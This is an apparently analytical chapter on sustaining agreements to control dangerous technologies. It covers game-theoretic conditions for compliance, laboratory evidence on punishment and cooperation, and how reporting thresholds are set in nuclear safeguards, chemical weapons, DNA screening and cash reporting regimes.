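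Suppose the parties agree to end the agreement for good as soon as anyone detects cheating. This is the harshest possible rule, and game theorists call it a grim trigger. A party that always complies gets *R* now, *dR* in the next period, *d*²*R* in the one after, and so on, for a total of *R*/(1 − *d*).

A party that cheats gets *T* in the current period. With probability *q* the others find out, and it then gets *P* in every later period. With probability 1 − *q* they notice nothing, and it can cheat again. If *V* is the total value of cheating until the others find out, then

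*V* = *T* + *d*[*qP*/(1 − *d*) + (1 − *q*)*V*]

Complying is at least as good as cheating when *R*/(1 − *d*) is no smaller than *V*. Solving the equation for *V* and rearranging gives the condition

*q* ≥ (1 − *d*)(*T* − *R*) / [*d*(*R* − *P*)]

The chance of detection needed to sustain the agreement rises with the temptation to cheat, *T* − *R*. It falls as the parties lose more from a collapse, *R* − *P*, and as they give more weight to the future.

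With the payoffs in the table and *d* at 0.9, the condition is *q* ≥ (0.1 × 2)/(0.9 × 2), or about 0.11. At that chance of detection, the others would take nine periods on average to notice cheating, but the cheater would still gain nothing overall, because the loss afterwards never ends. Complying is worth 30 in total, and so is cheating when the chance of detection is exactly one in nine.

The result depends heavily on how patient governments are. If *d* is only 0.5, perhaps because a government expects to lose power soon, the agreement holds only if the others are certain to detect every violation immediately.

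The condition must hold for every party, and each party has its own values for these quantities. A state that gains little from the agreement, or that could do quite well after its collapse, needs closer monitoring than one that depends on it. Even when the condition holds for every party, compliance is only one possible outcome. If Arvia and Belmark each expect the other to cheat, both will cheat, because neither can do better by complying alone. Talks and visible reporting can help them settle on compliance instead.

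The agreement also must have no known end date. If both sides know that it will expire after ten years, neither has anything to lose by cheating in the tenth. Both can foresee this, so neither has a reason to comply in the ninth year either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year.

### A technology that promises a decisive lead

Now suppose *T* is 40 instead of 5 and nothing else changes. The required chance of detection becomes (0.1 × 37)/(0.9 × 2), or about 2.06. A probability cannot exceed 1, so no amount of monitoring can sustain the agreement.

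The punishment for cheating is limited. If the agreement collapses, the cheater loses 2 points in every later period, and that total loss is worth 18 points today. If one period of cheating yields more than 18 extra points, cheating is worthwhile even when the others discover it immediately. With these numbers, the agreement fails once *T* exceeds 21.

A technology that gave its first owner a decisive military or economic lead could have a very large *T*. It could also remove the punishment, because a state with an overwhelming lead might be able to stop the others from pushing it down to *P*, as the formula requires. The formula omits the payoff to a state that complies while its rival cheats, because each party assumes that the others comply. If that payoff is defeat, even a slight doubt about the rival may start a race. The Acheson-Lilienthal consultants had the same worry about atomic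 bombs in 1946.

The agreement is more likely to hold if the lead takes time to build and the others can stop the work when they find it. Suppose a cheater must prepare in secret for several periods before collecting the 40 points, and gains nothing extra in the meantime. If the others discover the project, they halt it and the agreement ends. If the chance of detection is still one in nine per period, a project that needs four periods of preparation remains tempting, because it is worth about 32 points, compared with 30 for complying. A project that needs five is worth about 29.5, so a rational government will not start it.

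This calculation supports having a buffer. Better inspectors raise the chance of detection in each period, and a lower reporting threshold gives them more periods to look. But it applies only to a state that has not yet started. With one period of preparation left, the project is worth about 43, so a state at that point would probably want to finish.

### False alarms

So far only cheats have set off the alarm, but innocent losses can too. Most of Corland's four missing tonnes turned out to be a spoiled batch that it had burned.

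Edward Green and Robert Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied this difficulty in a cartel, a group of firms that agree to limit production to keep prices high. Each firm sees the market price but not how much the others produce, so a low price may mean that someone is cheating or that customers are buying less. In their model, the firms respond to any price below a chosen level with a price war of fixed length, then return to the agreement. No firm in the model cheats, but price wars still break out whenever demand is weak. The firms have to fight them even though they know no one has cheated, because cheating would become profitable if low prices went unpunished.

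False alarms do two kinds of damage to an agreement between states. They shorten its expected life, so each party has less to lose by cheating. They also expose honest parties to punishment, which reduces the reward for being honest. If *f* is the chance of a false alarm in a period when everyone complies, and any alarm ends the agreement for good, the condition becomes

*q* ≥ *f* + [1 − *d*(1 − *f*)](*T* − *R*) / [*d*(*R* − *P*)]

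Here *q* is the chance that a cheating party sets off an alarm for any reason. The table compares a permanent collapse with a five-period suspension, again with *T* at 5 and *d* at 0.9.

| Response to an alarm | False alarms per period | Detection chance needed | Average payoff from complying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent collapse | None | 0.11 | 3.0 |
| Permanent collapse | 5% | 0.21 | 2.4 |
| Five-period suspension | None | 0.27 | 3.0 |
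| Five-period suspension | 5% | 0.37 | 2.7 |

Under the harshest rule, an agreement with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 36% chance of surviving twenty periods, even if nobody ever cheats. A temporary suspension wastes less, but it is a milder threat, so the parties need better monitoring to make it work. They can also lower the false-alarm rate by checking records and asking questions before they respond, as Arvia and Belmark did when they met Corland in private.

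### Promises and fines in the laboratory

The theory assumes that people decide by unemotional calculation, and it gives little basis for predicting whether they will punish a cheat when doing so leaves them worse off. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, tested this by comparing agreements alone, fines alone and both together.

In each round, eight players received tokens and divided them between a safe market, which paid five cents a token, and a shared market, which paid well at first but less and less as the group put more into it. The group earned most when its members put a total of 36 tokens into the shared market. If each player considered only their own earnings, the total would be 64. Each player received 10 tokens per round in some groups and 25 in others, and those with 25 could break an agreement by a larger amount.

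*Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom 1998) summarizes this and related experiments. Players with 10 tokens earned 37% of the possible maximum when they could not talk. When they could meet face to face before each round, they earned close to 100% and broke their promises on only 19 of 368 occasions. They could not tell who had broken a promise, because the computer showed only the group's total. They scolded the unknown offender with remarks like "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon", and this was often enough.

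The table gives the results for players with 25 tokens, who faced a stronger temptation.

| What the players could do | Share of maximum earnings | Promises broken |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | −3% | – |
| Talk before every round | 62% | 13% |
| Fine one another without talking | 39% | – |
| Talk once, then fine one another | 85% | – |
| Agree on a plan and their own fines | 93% | 4% |
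| Have the same opportunity but fail to agree | 56% | 42% |

Players who could fine one another but not talk gained nothing, because the cost of the fines cancelled out the improvement. Some of those fined took "blind revenge" on players with low investments, whom they suspected of having fined them. Groups that talked once and then used fines earned 85% of the maximum, or 69% after subtracting the cost of the fines.

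Groups that designed their own penalties got the best results, but only six groups had the chance and four took it. Groups that could agree on a system of fines may have been more cooperative to begin with, so the rules probably don't explain all of their success.

Ostrom also observed that players were willing to pay to fine others, and even did so too often, but did not use grim triggers. They scolded or fined an offender and carried on. The low detection figure of 0.11 therefore looks optimistic for real agreements, because it relies on a threat that people seem reluctant to carry out.

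Later evidence is less favourable to fines. *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2016) used another shared-resource game and found that fines did not increase cooperation, whether or not players could talk. Informal agreements did significantly more to solve the cooperation problem. Both experiments suggest that rivals should put at least as much effort into agreeing on what everyone ought to do as into arranging penalties.

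### The early cost of punishment

The best-known evidence in favour of fines comes from a simpler game. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) put 112 students into groups of four. Each student received 20 tokens per round and could keep them or give some to a common project. Each token contributed paid 0.4 tokens to every member of the group, so it left the giver 0.6 tokens worse off but earned the group 1.6 in total.

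The students played ten rounds in which they could only contribute and ten in which they could also punish. In the punishment rounds, they saw what each of the others had given and could pay to reduce another player's income. They knew when the game would end, so if all of them had been purely selfish, none would have contributed or paid to punish anyone.

In groups that stayed together, students contributed an average of 7.5 tokens without punishment and 17.0 with it. In groups whose members changed every round, the averages were 3.7 and 11.5. In the last round with punishment, 82.5% of the students in the stable groups gave all 20 tokens, although nobody could punish them in a later round. Students also punished in a version where no two of them met twice, so they can't have been hoping to benefit from the offender's better behaviour. Fehr and Gächter attribute this to anger, and students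 who imagined meeting a free rider did report strong annoyance.

Punishment usually led players to contribute more. In the stable groups, those fined after contributing less than all their tokens raised their contributions in the next round in 89% of cases, by 4.6 tokens on average.

But the benefits took time. In the first round, groups that could punish earned about 40% less than groups that couldn't, because they spent heavily on fines. Stable groups were ahead by the fourth round, while groups with changing members needed nine rounds. By the final round, the gains were about 20% for stable groups and 10% for changing ones. Players risked only tokens while they learned that the others were serious, but rivals with a dangerous technology could go through sanctions, arms build-ups or a war scare in the same period.

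### When players punish the honest

Most of the early experiments took place in a few rich Western countries. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran a very similar game with 1,120 students in 16 cities, from Boston and Melbourne to Riyadh and Muscat. Each token a student spent on punishment took three from the target. Groups stayed the same for ten rounds, but members did not learn who had punished them.

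Students in every city punished free riders, but in some cities they also punished people who had contributed at least as much as they had. This was rare in Boston, Melbourne and Nottingham, and common in Muscat, Athens and Riyadh. In some cities, students punished these contributors as harshly as free riders. When punishment was allowed, average contributions ranged from 29% to 90% of the tokens across cities, and they were lower where students punished these contributors more.

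Revenge explains part of the pattern. With all the cities pooled, students who were punished more in one round were more likely to punish contributors in the next, presumably because contributors were the most likely to have fined them. Herrmann and colleagues also found more punishment of contributors in countries with weak rule of law and weak norms against things like tax evasion. The study compared groups of students, and 16 cities are too few to show which features of a society matter most.

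In arms control, too, a state that reports a violation may invite retaliation from the violator, and other states may then prefer to keep quiet. Suspicion could also fall on the wrong party, as it did in the laboratory.

Punishment can even enforce a bad rule. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* describes a game in which contributing to a common project made the group poorer. Groups of four still contributed more when members could punish one another, because many players thought contributing was the right thing to do. If governments set a threshold in the wrong place, strict enforcement may only make them defend it more stubbornly.

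Fines seem to work better when people know what they are for. In *Punish and Voice*, some players could send messages about how others ought to behave, some could punish, and some could do both. After several rounds, players who could do both contributed an average of 14.5 tokens, compared with 10.7 for those who could only punish and 9.9 for those who could only send messages, although the difference among the three was not quite significant at the 5% level. When the experimenters later removed both options, players who had had both still contributed 9.1 tokens, compared with 3.8 for those who had only been able to punish.

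### Handing punishment to one enforcer

If players lose out by punishing each other and can abuse the power to punish, they may do better to choose a system with clear penalties or appoint someone to punish for them. Experimenters have tried both approaches.

Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach (2006), in *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions*, let 84 people choose in each of 30 rounds between a group whose members could reward and punish one another and a group whose members could not. Most people at first chose the group without punishment, but almost everyone eventually moved to the group with it, where contributions were high. Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023), in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories. Five laboratories reproduced the result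 on all the criteria set in advance, and the other two found weaker effects in the same direction.

This is good evidence that people can learn to accept penalties without anyone imposing them. But players who stayed in the other group could not harm those who left, whereas a state that stays outside an agreement on a dangerous pathogen still threatens all the members.

In *Centralized Sanctioning and Legitimate Authority Promote Cooperation in Humans* (2011), Delia Baldassarri and Guy Grossman tested central enforcement with 1,543 farmers from 50 producer cooperatives in Uganda. The farmers played a contribution game in which only one person, the monitor, could punish. Some groups elected their monitor, and others had one chosen by lottery. Farmers contributed more with a monitor than without one, and they responded better to an elected monitor than to a random one, although both had the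 same powers. The enforcer's legitimacy therefore mattered in addition to its power to punish. However, the farmers already belonged to working cooperatives and had experience electing leaders, an advantage that suspicious governments lack.

In the game studied in *Building the Leviathan* (Gross, Méder and colleagues, 2016), players created their own enforcer by giving someone else their power to punish. Punishment among equals did not stop free riding, but groups that could transfer power kept cooperating. Players who contributed but disliked punishing gave their power to those willing to use it for the group.

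Groups may settle on an enforcer without discussing it. In *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors*, Diekmann and Przepiorka (2015) made it cheaper for some players to punish than for others. The rest tended to leave punishment to the strongest player, who often punished even at a loss. Smaller states similarly leave costly sanctions to a great power, but this arrangement is weak when the great power is itself suspected of breaking the agreement.

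Players who contribute to a shared project may still leave the cost of enforcement to others. *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment to maintain the commons* (2012) compared punishment by individual players with punishment through a fund that players paid into beforehand, much as taxpayers support a police force. Most players chose the fund when the rules also penalized those who contributed to the project but did not pay for punishment. A treaty can similarly require members to contribute to the inspection budget as a condition of membership.

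The enforcer's incentives matter too. *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* (2025) reports an experiment with 950 people in which one player received $20 and chose whether to keep it or split it equally with another. A third player could take $5 or $10 from the first. When the third player could earn a bonus for punishing, people cooperated less, presumably because a penalty no longer clearly meant that someone had behaved badly. An inspectorate would have a similar problem if its budget grew with the number of violations it found.

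These results leave many options between everyone punishing everyone and a world authority. The review *Punishment* (2019) describes the results for punishment among equals as relatively mixed, but cites a series of experiments in which punishment promoted cooperation better when the players decided on it by consensus. Rivals could do this by judging a violation together and then carrying out the response separately, although requiring full consensus would give the accused a veto.

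### Local and global enforcement in a model

Laboratory groups are too small to show whether one large enforcer would do better than many small ones. *A Bottom-up Institutional Approach to Cooperative Governance of Risky Commons* (Vítor Vasconcelos, Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco, 2013) examines the question using a mathematical model developed with climate change in mind.

The model has a population that repeatedly splits into small groups. Everybody begins with the same wealth. Some members contribute part of it to prevent a disaster, while others contribute nothing. A third type contributes and also pays a tax to support an institution that fines the free riders. If too few members of a group contribute, with some probability everyone in the group loses whatever they have left. Members tend to copy those who are doing better, so successful behaviour spreads.

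The modellers compared two ways of organizing the fines. In the global version, a single institution covers the whole population and begins work only when enough people pay for it. In the local version, each group gets its own institution as soon as enough of its members support one.

Local institutions led to widespread cooperation, especially when people thought the risk of disaster was low. A global institution improved cooperation only slightly at best. A global institution is hard to start because it needs many supporters before it can fine anyone, and until then they pay a tax that funds no enforcement. A local institution can start with a few committed members, and others copy them once they see the group doing well.

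The model gives a clear reason to begin with a small club of willing states instead of waiting for a universal treaty. Its main weakness as a guide to dangerous technology is that a group in the model that contributes too little ruins only its own members, whereas states that tolerated careless work on a virus could ruin everyone. The model also assumes that people can learn from failed groups over many rounds and that an institution with enough supporters can collect its fines.

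### From students to states

Experiments on "mutual" punishment probably overstate how well it would work between rival states, because the games contain more central authority than their descriptions suggest. When one student fined another, the experimenter's computer deducted the money, and the target could not refuse to pay, hide the money or threaten the person who imposed the fine. Rival states have to enforce penalties themselves, and can do so only as far as their power and their willingness to accept losses allow.

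Detection was also unusually easy. In the games with punishment, players generally saw what every other member had contributed, which amounts to setting *q* at 1. These experiments are therefore evidence about how people respond to a known violation, but they provide very little evidence about how well a regime would work if the parties had to search for hidden factories. In some rounds, Ostrom's players saw only the group total, which is closer to real monitoring, but even that total was accurate.

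The stakes were small as well. Fehr and Gächter's students earned an average of $34 for about two hours, including $12.50 for turning up. No player could win enough in one round to stop the others from ever punishing again. The experiments resemble the case where *T* is 5 and offer almost no evidence on the case where *T* is 40.

Governments differ from the students in laboratory experiments in ways that could make an agreement easier or harder to keep. Officials have months to study the evidence and staff to question it, so they may be less likely to retaliate in anger. But they may also be less willing to punish a violation when doing so harms their own country, since in the laboratory that willingness depended partly on anger. Officials also answer to voters, generals and companies who may want different things from the agreement.

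The experiments refute the claim that people without an outside enforcer will always cheat one another. They also give negotiators some reason to talk before they punish and to let the parties write their own penalties. The size of the effects is much less likely to carry over to states, because it varied widely even among students playing the same game in different cities.

Players in a laboratory also know their payoffs because the experimenter tells them. Governments have to guess what a new technology will be worth, and they may guess differently. An agreement that would hold if every government believed *T* was 5 can fail if one believes it is 40. Sharing research on what the technology can do would help correct that estimate if it were exaggerated, but if the research confirmed it, every party would have a stronger reason to cheat.

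## How is a threshold chosen?

Governments that want to manage a technology by thresholds must agree on what to count, over what period, and how to treat an activity that someone has split into small pieces. They also need to set the threshold somewhat below the dangerous amount and decide when to reconsider it. The table shows what the designers of four existing regimes chose.

| Regime | What counts | Level | Counting period | What happens at that level |
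|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | Plutonium, or uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium | 8 kg or 25 kg | The time between two stocktakes | Inspectors aim to detect a loss this large |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Weight of a listed chemical at one plant | 1 kg to 30 tonnes for most listed chemicals | A calendar year | The state declares the plant |
| US DNA screening | Length of the sequence, in nucleotides (letters of the genetic code) | 50 | Each order | The supplier checks the sequence |
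| US cash reporting | Dollars in cash | More than 10,000 | One business day | The bank files a report |

Only the chemical and cash figures are reporting thresholds in the strict sense. States under nuclear safeguards must declare almost all their nuclear material, and the 8 kg and 25 kg figures guide the inspectors' work. In DNA screening, length triggers a check, and only suspicious orders are reported to the authorities.

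### What to measure

A good threshold is based on a quantity that increases with the danger, that outsiders can measure, and that is hard to disguise. It is also set high enough that few harmless activities reach it.

Plutonium does well on all of these tests. A bomb needs kilograms of it, instruments can detect its radiation, and hardly anyone outside the nuclear industry handles that much. Total weight is a poor measure for uranium, because a tonne of natural uranium is far less dangerous than a tonne of bomb-grade metal. The IAEA therefore counts uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Its 2022 safeguards glossary gives a figure of 25 kg of uranium-235 if that isotope makes up at least 20% of the uranium, and 75 kg if it makes up less, because the material would need further enrichment. The glossary's alternative figure for natural uranium is 10 tonnes, which contains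 about 70 kg of uranium-235, close to the 75 kg figure.

A threshold set by weight has to depend on the chemical. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, and sets several thresholds. A state must declare any plant that makes, processes or uses more than 1 kg a year of BZ, a drug once stockpiled to incapacitate soldiers. The threshold is one tonne for thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both inks and mustard gas, and 30 tonnes of production for phosgene, which killed soldiers in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. A single threshold for all three would either miss a dangerous stock of BZ or cover many ordinary factories.

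The length of a DNA sequence is a weak guide to danger, since a long stretch of a garden plant's genome is harmless and a short piece of a toxin gene may not be. Length works only as a first filter, before the supplier compares the sequence with a list of dangerous ones. Laboratories order enormous numbers of strands about 20 letters long for routine tests, and a sequence that short can match part of a pathogen's genome by coincidence. With a minimum length, suppliers don't have to investigate those matches.

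Cash is easy to count, but a large deposit is even weaker evidence for an investigator, because most people who deposit a lot of cash run shops or restaurants. Negotiators may choose a poor unit because it is easy to measure. In the early 1970s American and Soviet negotiators limited missile launchers, which satellites could see, and both countries went on to put several warheads on each missile.

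### From the dangerous amount to a figure

The nuclear figures come from an estimate of how much material a bomb requires. The IAEA calls each one a "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which the possibility of a state making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. It includes material unavoidably lost in processing. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, so the 8 kg figure for plutonium allows about 2 kg for losses.

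Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, explains that people often mistake the significant quantity for the least material that could make a bomb. The US Department of Energy uses a smaller figure for plutonium, 4 kg, because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. If that figure is right, a state could divert 5 kg, enough for a weapon, without reaching the amount that inspections are meant to catch.

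The IAEA could close this gap by adopting the lower figure, but Moore estimates that inspectors would then have to visit about twice as often. The agency is short of money and its members would have to pay for the extra visits, so this technical choice has become political. The same is true of any threshold that determines how much checking a regime must do.

The chemical treaty eases this problem by setting a second, higher threshold for routine inspections. For chemicals on the second schedule, the inspection threshold is ten times the declaration threshold. A plant that uses more than one tonne of thiodiglycol must be declared, but inspectors visit it routinely only if it uses more than ten tonnes. For chemicals on the third schedule, inspections begin above 200 tonnes. Declarations take little enough work to cover many plants, while inspectors can concentrate on the larger ones.

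### Why rivals settle on round numbers

Technical advice usually gives negotiators a range. The chemists of Arvia, Belmark and Corland might have said that any reporting threshold from 15 to 25 tonnes would give enough warning, but the governments would still have had to choose a figure within that range.

The economist Thomas Schelling explained how people solve such problems in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York City if the two had not arranged a place or time. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Noon was better than 11:40 only because each person expected the other to think of it. Schelling called such an answer a focal point.

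Focal points also help people who want different things. Suppose Arvia prefers a high threshold and Belmark a low one, but both would accept anything in the range. If Arvia gives way to 19.3 tonnes, Belmark has no reason to think Arvia would refuse 19.2. Arvia can stop more convincingly at 20 tonnes, because both sides can see why someone would stop there. Schelling's example was a car salesman who quotes a rock-bottom price of $2,507.63, which practically invites the customer to ask for $7.63 off.

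The most conspicuous number is zero. Schelling pointed out that "no gas" was a simple rule for enemies in wartime, whereas "some gas" would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom. Parties that want to keep a dual-use technology's benefits have to look for a conspicuous threshold above zero.

A conspicuous threshold may not coincide with a change in the danger. Uranium, for example, doesn't suddenly become usable in weapons at 20% enrichment. Moore was responding to an article by Edwin Lyman, of the Union of Concerned Scientists, about the risks of uranium enriched to just below that level. It makes sense to choose a round number only from among figures that the evidence supports equally well.

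### Counting periods and split activities

Anyone who knows a reporting threshold can try to stay below it. Drug dealers who want to avoid the US report on large cash transactions split a large deposit into several smaller ones, which is called "smurfing" or structuring. In 1987 the US Treasury responded by requiring banks to add up a day's transactions when they know the same person is behind them.

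Structuring continued. *Modernizing the BSA for Financial Crime in the 21st Century*, testimony from the Cato Institute, a think tank critical of these rules, lists transactions below $10,000 among the most common reasons banks file a separate report on suspicious activity. Some of those customers are surely innocent, so the filings measure how often banks suspect structuring, not how often it occurs.

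The adding-up rule also has drawbacks. *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), by GAO, the US Congress's auditor, found that the rule was unclear to banks in places and that some police agencies got no use from large reports that lumped unrelated people together. An adding-up rule needs to combine activity under the same control, as the national totals did in the three-state case, without combining unrelated people.

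DNA suppliers face a harder version of the problem because no single supplier sees all of a customer's orders. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports a warning from Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that a would-be terrorist could buy many short pieces from different companies and join them. Lowering the minimum from 200 letters to 50 forces anyone who tries this to use about four times as many pieces, which takes more skill and leaves more chances for a mistake. To detect such split orders, competing companies would have to pool records of orders that look harmless individually.

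The length of the counting period matters in a similar way. A plant that lost 700 grams of plutonium a month would lose less than a significant quantity, which is 8 kg, in any one month but more than that in a year. The IAEA calls this protracted diversion and looks for it by balancing the plant's material accounts over the whole period between stocktakes. A year is too long to wait if someone takes 8 kg at once, so inspectors also make interim checks. The chemical treaty uses calendar years, but for chemicals on the second schedule it covers plants that passed the threshold in any of the previous three years or are expected to pass it in the next. A company therefore cannot avoid coverage by producing heavily only every other year.

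Vague rules are harder to game than precise ones. American banks must report "suspicious" activity, a term with no precise definition, so criminals cannot be sure what will give them away. Vague rules would work badly between rival states, however, because a state accused of breaking one could always say it had understood the rule differently.

### How large a buffer to leave

The buffer has to cover everything that can happen between the moment a party crosses the reporting threshold and the moment the others can stop it. Let *D* be the dangerous amount and *g* the fastest rate at which a party could add to its stock. Let *t* be the total delay before an effective response, including the wait for the next declaration. The reporting threshold *r* should then satisfy

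*r* ≤ *D* − *gt*

In the three-state case, *D* is 100 tonnes and *g* is 40 tonnes a year. Declarations come once a year, so a build-up may go unreported for twelve months. If checking takes another three months and sanctions take three more to work, *t* is a year and a half and the threshold can be no higher than 40 tonnes. The governments chose 20, which gives them six months to spare.

If Corland could double its output in an emergency, *g* would be 80 and the formula would give a threshold of minus 20 tonnes, so no threshold would be low enough with annual reports. With quarterly declarations, *t* would fall to nine months and a threshold of 40 tonnes would work again. Faster reporting can therefore substitute for a larger buffer, and it can work in cases where no buffer would be large enough.

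How quickly a diversion must be detected also depends on the form of the material. The IAEA estimates that a state could turn plutonium metal into bomb components in seven to ten days. It allows one to three months for plutonium in used reactor fuel and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. These estimates assume that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs, and they leave out the time to move the material and assemble the weapon. Both choices shorten the estimates, which is safer than overestimating the time available.

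### Too many reports

A larger buffer means a lower reporting threshold, which brings in more harmless cases. For example, the US Treasury set the threshold for reporting cash transactions at $10,000 in 1972, equivalent to about $72,880 in 2023, and never adjusted it for inflation. Banks and other businesses filed roughly 167 million of these reports in the ten fiscal years to 2023. Over that time, police and other agencies opened about 5.4% of the reports in the Treasury's main database. GAO calculated that adjusting the threshold for inflation would have cut the number of reports by at least 90% every year since 2014.

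An unopened report may still be useful, because it can help an investigator years later and because the rule forces criminals to split their deposits, which slows them down. But GAO's *Money Laundering* (1994) concluded that the number of filings, which then totaled nearly 50 million, could fall substantially without harming law enforcement. A later analysis by the Treasury's financial crimes office, which GAO cited, found that doubling the threshold would have removed 65% of the cash reports filed in 2018.

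Takáts (2011) argues in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* that fear of punishment can make the problem worse. He studies suspicious-activity reports, which depend on a bank's judgement. In his model, a bank sees imperfect warning signs and is fined if it fails to report a transaction that turns out to be money laundering, but not if it reports an innocent customer. If the fine is very small, the bank doesn't bother to look, but if it is very large, the bank reports everything and the government learns no more than it would from no reports.

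Suppose, for illustration, that one transaction in 100 is laundering, and that warning signs appear in 90% of laundering transactions and 10% of legitimate ones. If a bank reports only the transactions with warning signs, about one report in 12 is a real case, compared with one in 100 if it reports every transaction.

A transaction without warning signs still has about one chance in 900 of being laundering. If a report costs $50 to file and the government would uncover 5% of unreported laundering cases, the bank saves money by reporting even these transactions once the fine for failing to report laundering exceeds about $890,000. Takáts therefore recommends lower fines or charging banks a fee for each report.

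Takáts's evidence from the United States fits his model but is not strong. According to the 2006 version of his paper, the Treasury office's fines for failing to report rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The number of reports from banks grew by about 20,000 a year from 1997 to 2000 and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004, while money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. But the September 2001 attacks changed the priorities of banks and prosecutors, which could explain much of the pattern.

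Studies of other countries disagree. *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data* (Unger and van Waarden, 2009) found that reports became more numerous and less informative in most of the countries it studied, though not in the Netherlands. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) had better data for testing cause and effect, because it tracked the reports Italian banks filed before and after inspections. Inspected banks filed more reports, and the increase was not confined to low-quality reports. Pressure to report can evidently produce useful reports as well as uninformative ones.

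States that fear an accusation of concealment have the same incentive to report too much as Takáts's banks. They could even bury a worrying fact in thousands of pages of harmless declarations. An agreement can discourage this by requiring a few well-defined figures and by treating a misleading excess of data as a breach in itself.

### Revising the number

A fixed threshold can stop matching the danger even if the agreement doesn't change. Inflation made the cash-reporting threshold stricter every year. Technical advances usually make a threshold looser, as the chemist's new process did in the three-state case.

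US rules on DNA screening have changed several times. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces them back to 2010, when the government first issued guidance as a voluntary best practice. A 2024 framework asked suppliers to check sequences of 200 letters or more. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the length checked at a time was due to fall to 50 letters in October 2026, which gave suppliers time to prepare. But an executive order of May 2025 told agencies to revise or replace the framework, according to *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, from the health department's preparedness office (ASPR). This left suppliers unsure what would follow.

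The replacement came on 5 November 2026. Under the new policy, scientists with federal funding for life-science research may buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen every order of 50 letters or more. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, welcomes the stronger checks but points out that the rule doesn't cover privately funded laboratories. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, and the government is to review it at least every four years. Four years is a long time in this field, but this is much better than the cash report, which has gone half a century without a scheduled review.

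A threshold can also vary from place to place. In 2026 the US Treasury required some money-transfer businesses in Texas and New Mexico to report cash transactions of $1,000 or more (Blankenship, 2026, *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions*). A government can do this within its own borders, but among rival states, one given a stricter threshold than the others would probably see it as an insult, even if the risk there were greater.

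A threshold agreed between states is harder to revise because they expect one another to keep using the old number, and any change helps some of them more than others. The IAEA's uranium figures have stayed the same since at least 1980. Members of the chemical treaty can make technical changes to its lists without full renegotiation. Under a simplified procedure, a proposal from the treaty's executive council takes effect unless a member objects within 90 days. In 2019 the members added the Novichok family of nerve agents, after an attack with one in England the year before. Parties can also agree on a formula in advance, for example by tying the threshold to a fixed share of the latest estimate of the dangerous amount, but they then have to trust whoever makes the estimate.

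### When nobody knows where the danger begins

All these methods assume that the dangerous amount is roughly known. That is reasonable for plutonium, where the main estimates differ by a factor of two, but much less so for new pathogens or advanced AI. Economists have used laboratory games about climate change to study how people behave when crossing a threshold would cause disaster, and whether knowing where the threshold is changes what they do.

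In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Manfred Milinski and colleagues put students into 30 groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, students could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If a group collected €120 by the end, its members kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing it all, depending on the group. Everybody knew the target and the chance of loss.

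A student who gave a fair share of €20 was certain to keep €20 if the group reached its target. A student who gave nothing, in a group that failed, would keep an average of €4 when the risk was 90%, €20 when it was 50% and €36 when it was 10%. At 90% risk, five of the ten groups reached the target and the other five only just missed it. One group in ten succeeded at 50%, and none did at 10%. People therefore needed to believe that crossing the threshold would probably hurt them, as well as know exactly where it lay.

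Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg (2012) made the location of the threshold uncertain in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*. Their groups had ten members, each with €20 in a fund and 20 chips to keep or contribute. If kept, ten of a player's chips were worth €0.10 each and the other ten €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group contributed too few chips, catastrophe struck and each member lost €15. Before contributing, players could propose a group target and pledge an amount, but neither was binding.

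In some groups, everyone knew that avoiding the catastrophe took 150 chips. If each player plans to give 15, nobody gains by holding one back, because saving €1 would cost that player €15. Each player ends up with €32.50 if they all give 15, compared with €20 if they all give only their ten cheap chips and the catastrophe happens. The players' main problem is trusting the others to do their part, and most groups managed it.

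In other groups the necessary number could be anything from 100 to 200, with every value equally likely. Each extra chip in that range lowers the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the player who gives it. With the €0.05 return, the player gets €0.20, which justifies giving a cheap chip but not one worth €1. Self-interested players therefore stop at a total of 100, where catastrophe is virtually certain. The group would gain €2 from each extra chip, so it ought to give all 200. Cooperation collapsed in these groups, but not in groups that knew the threshold and were uncertain about the size of the loss.

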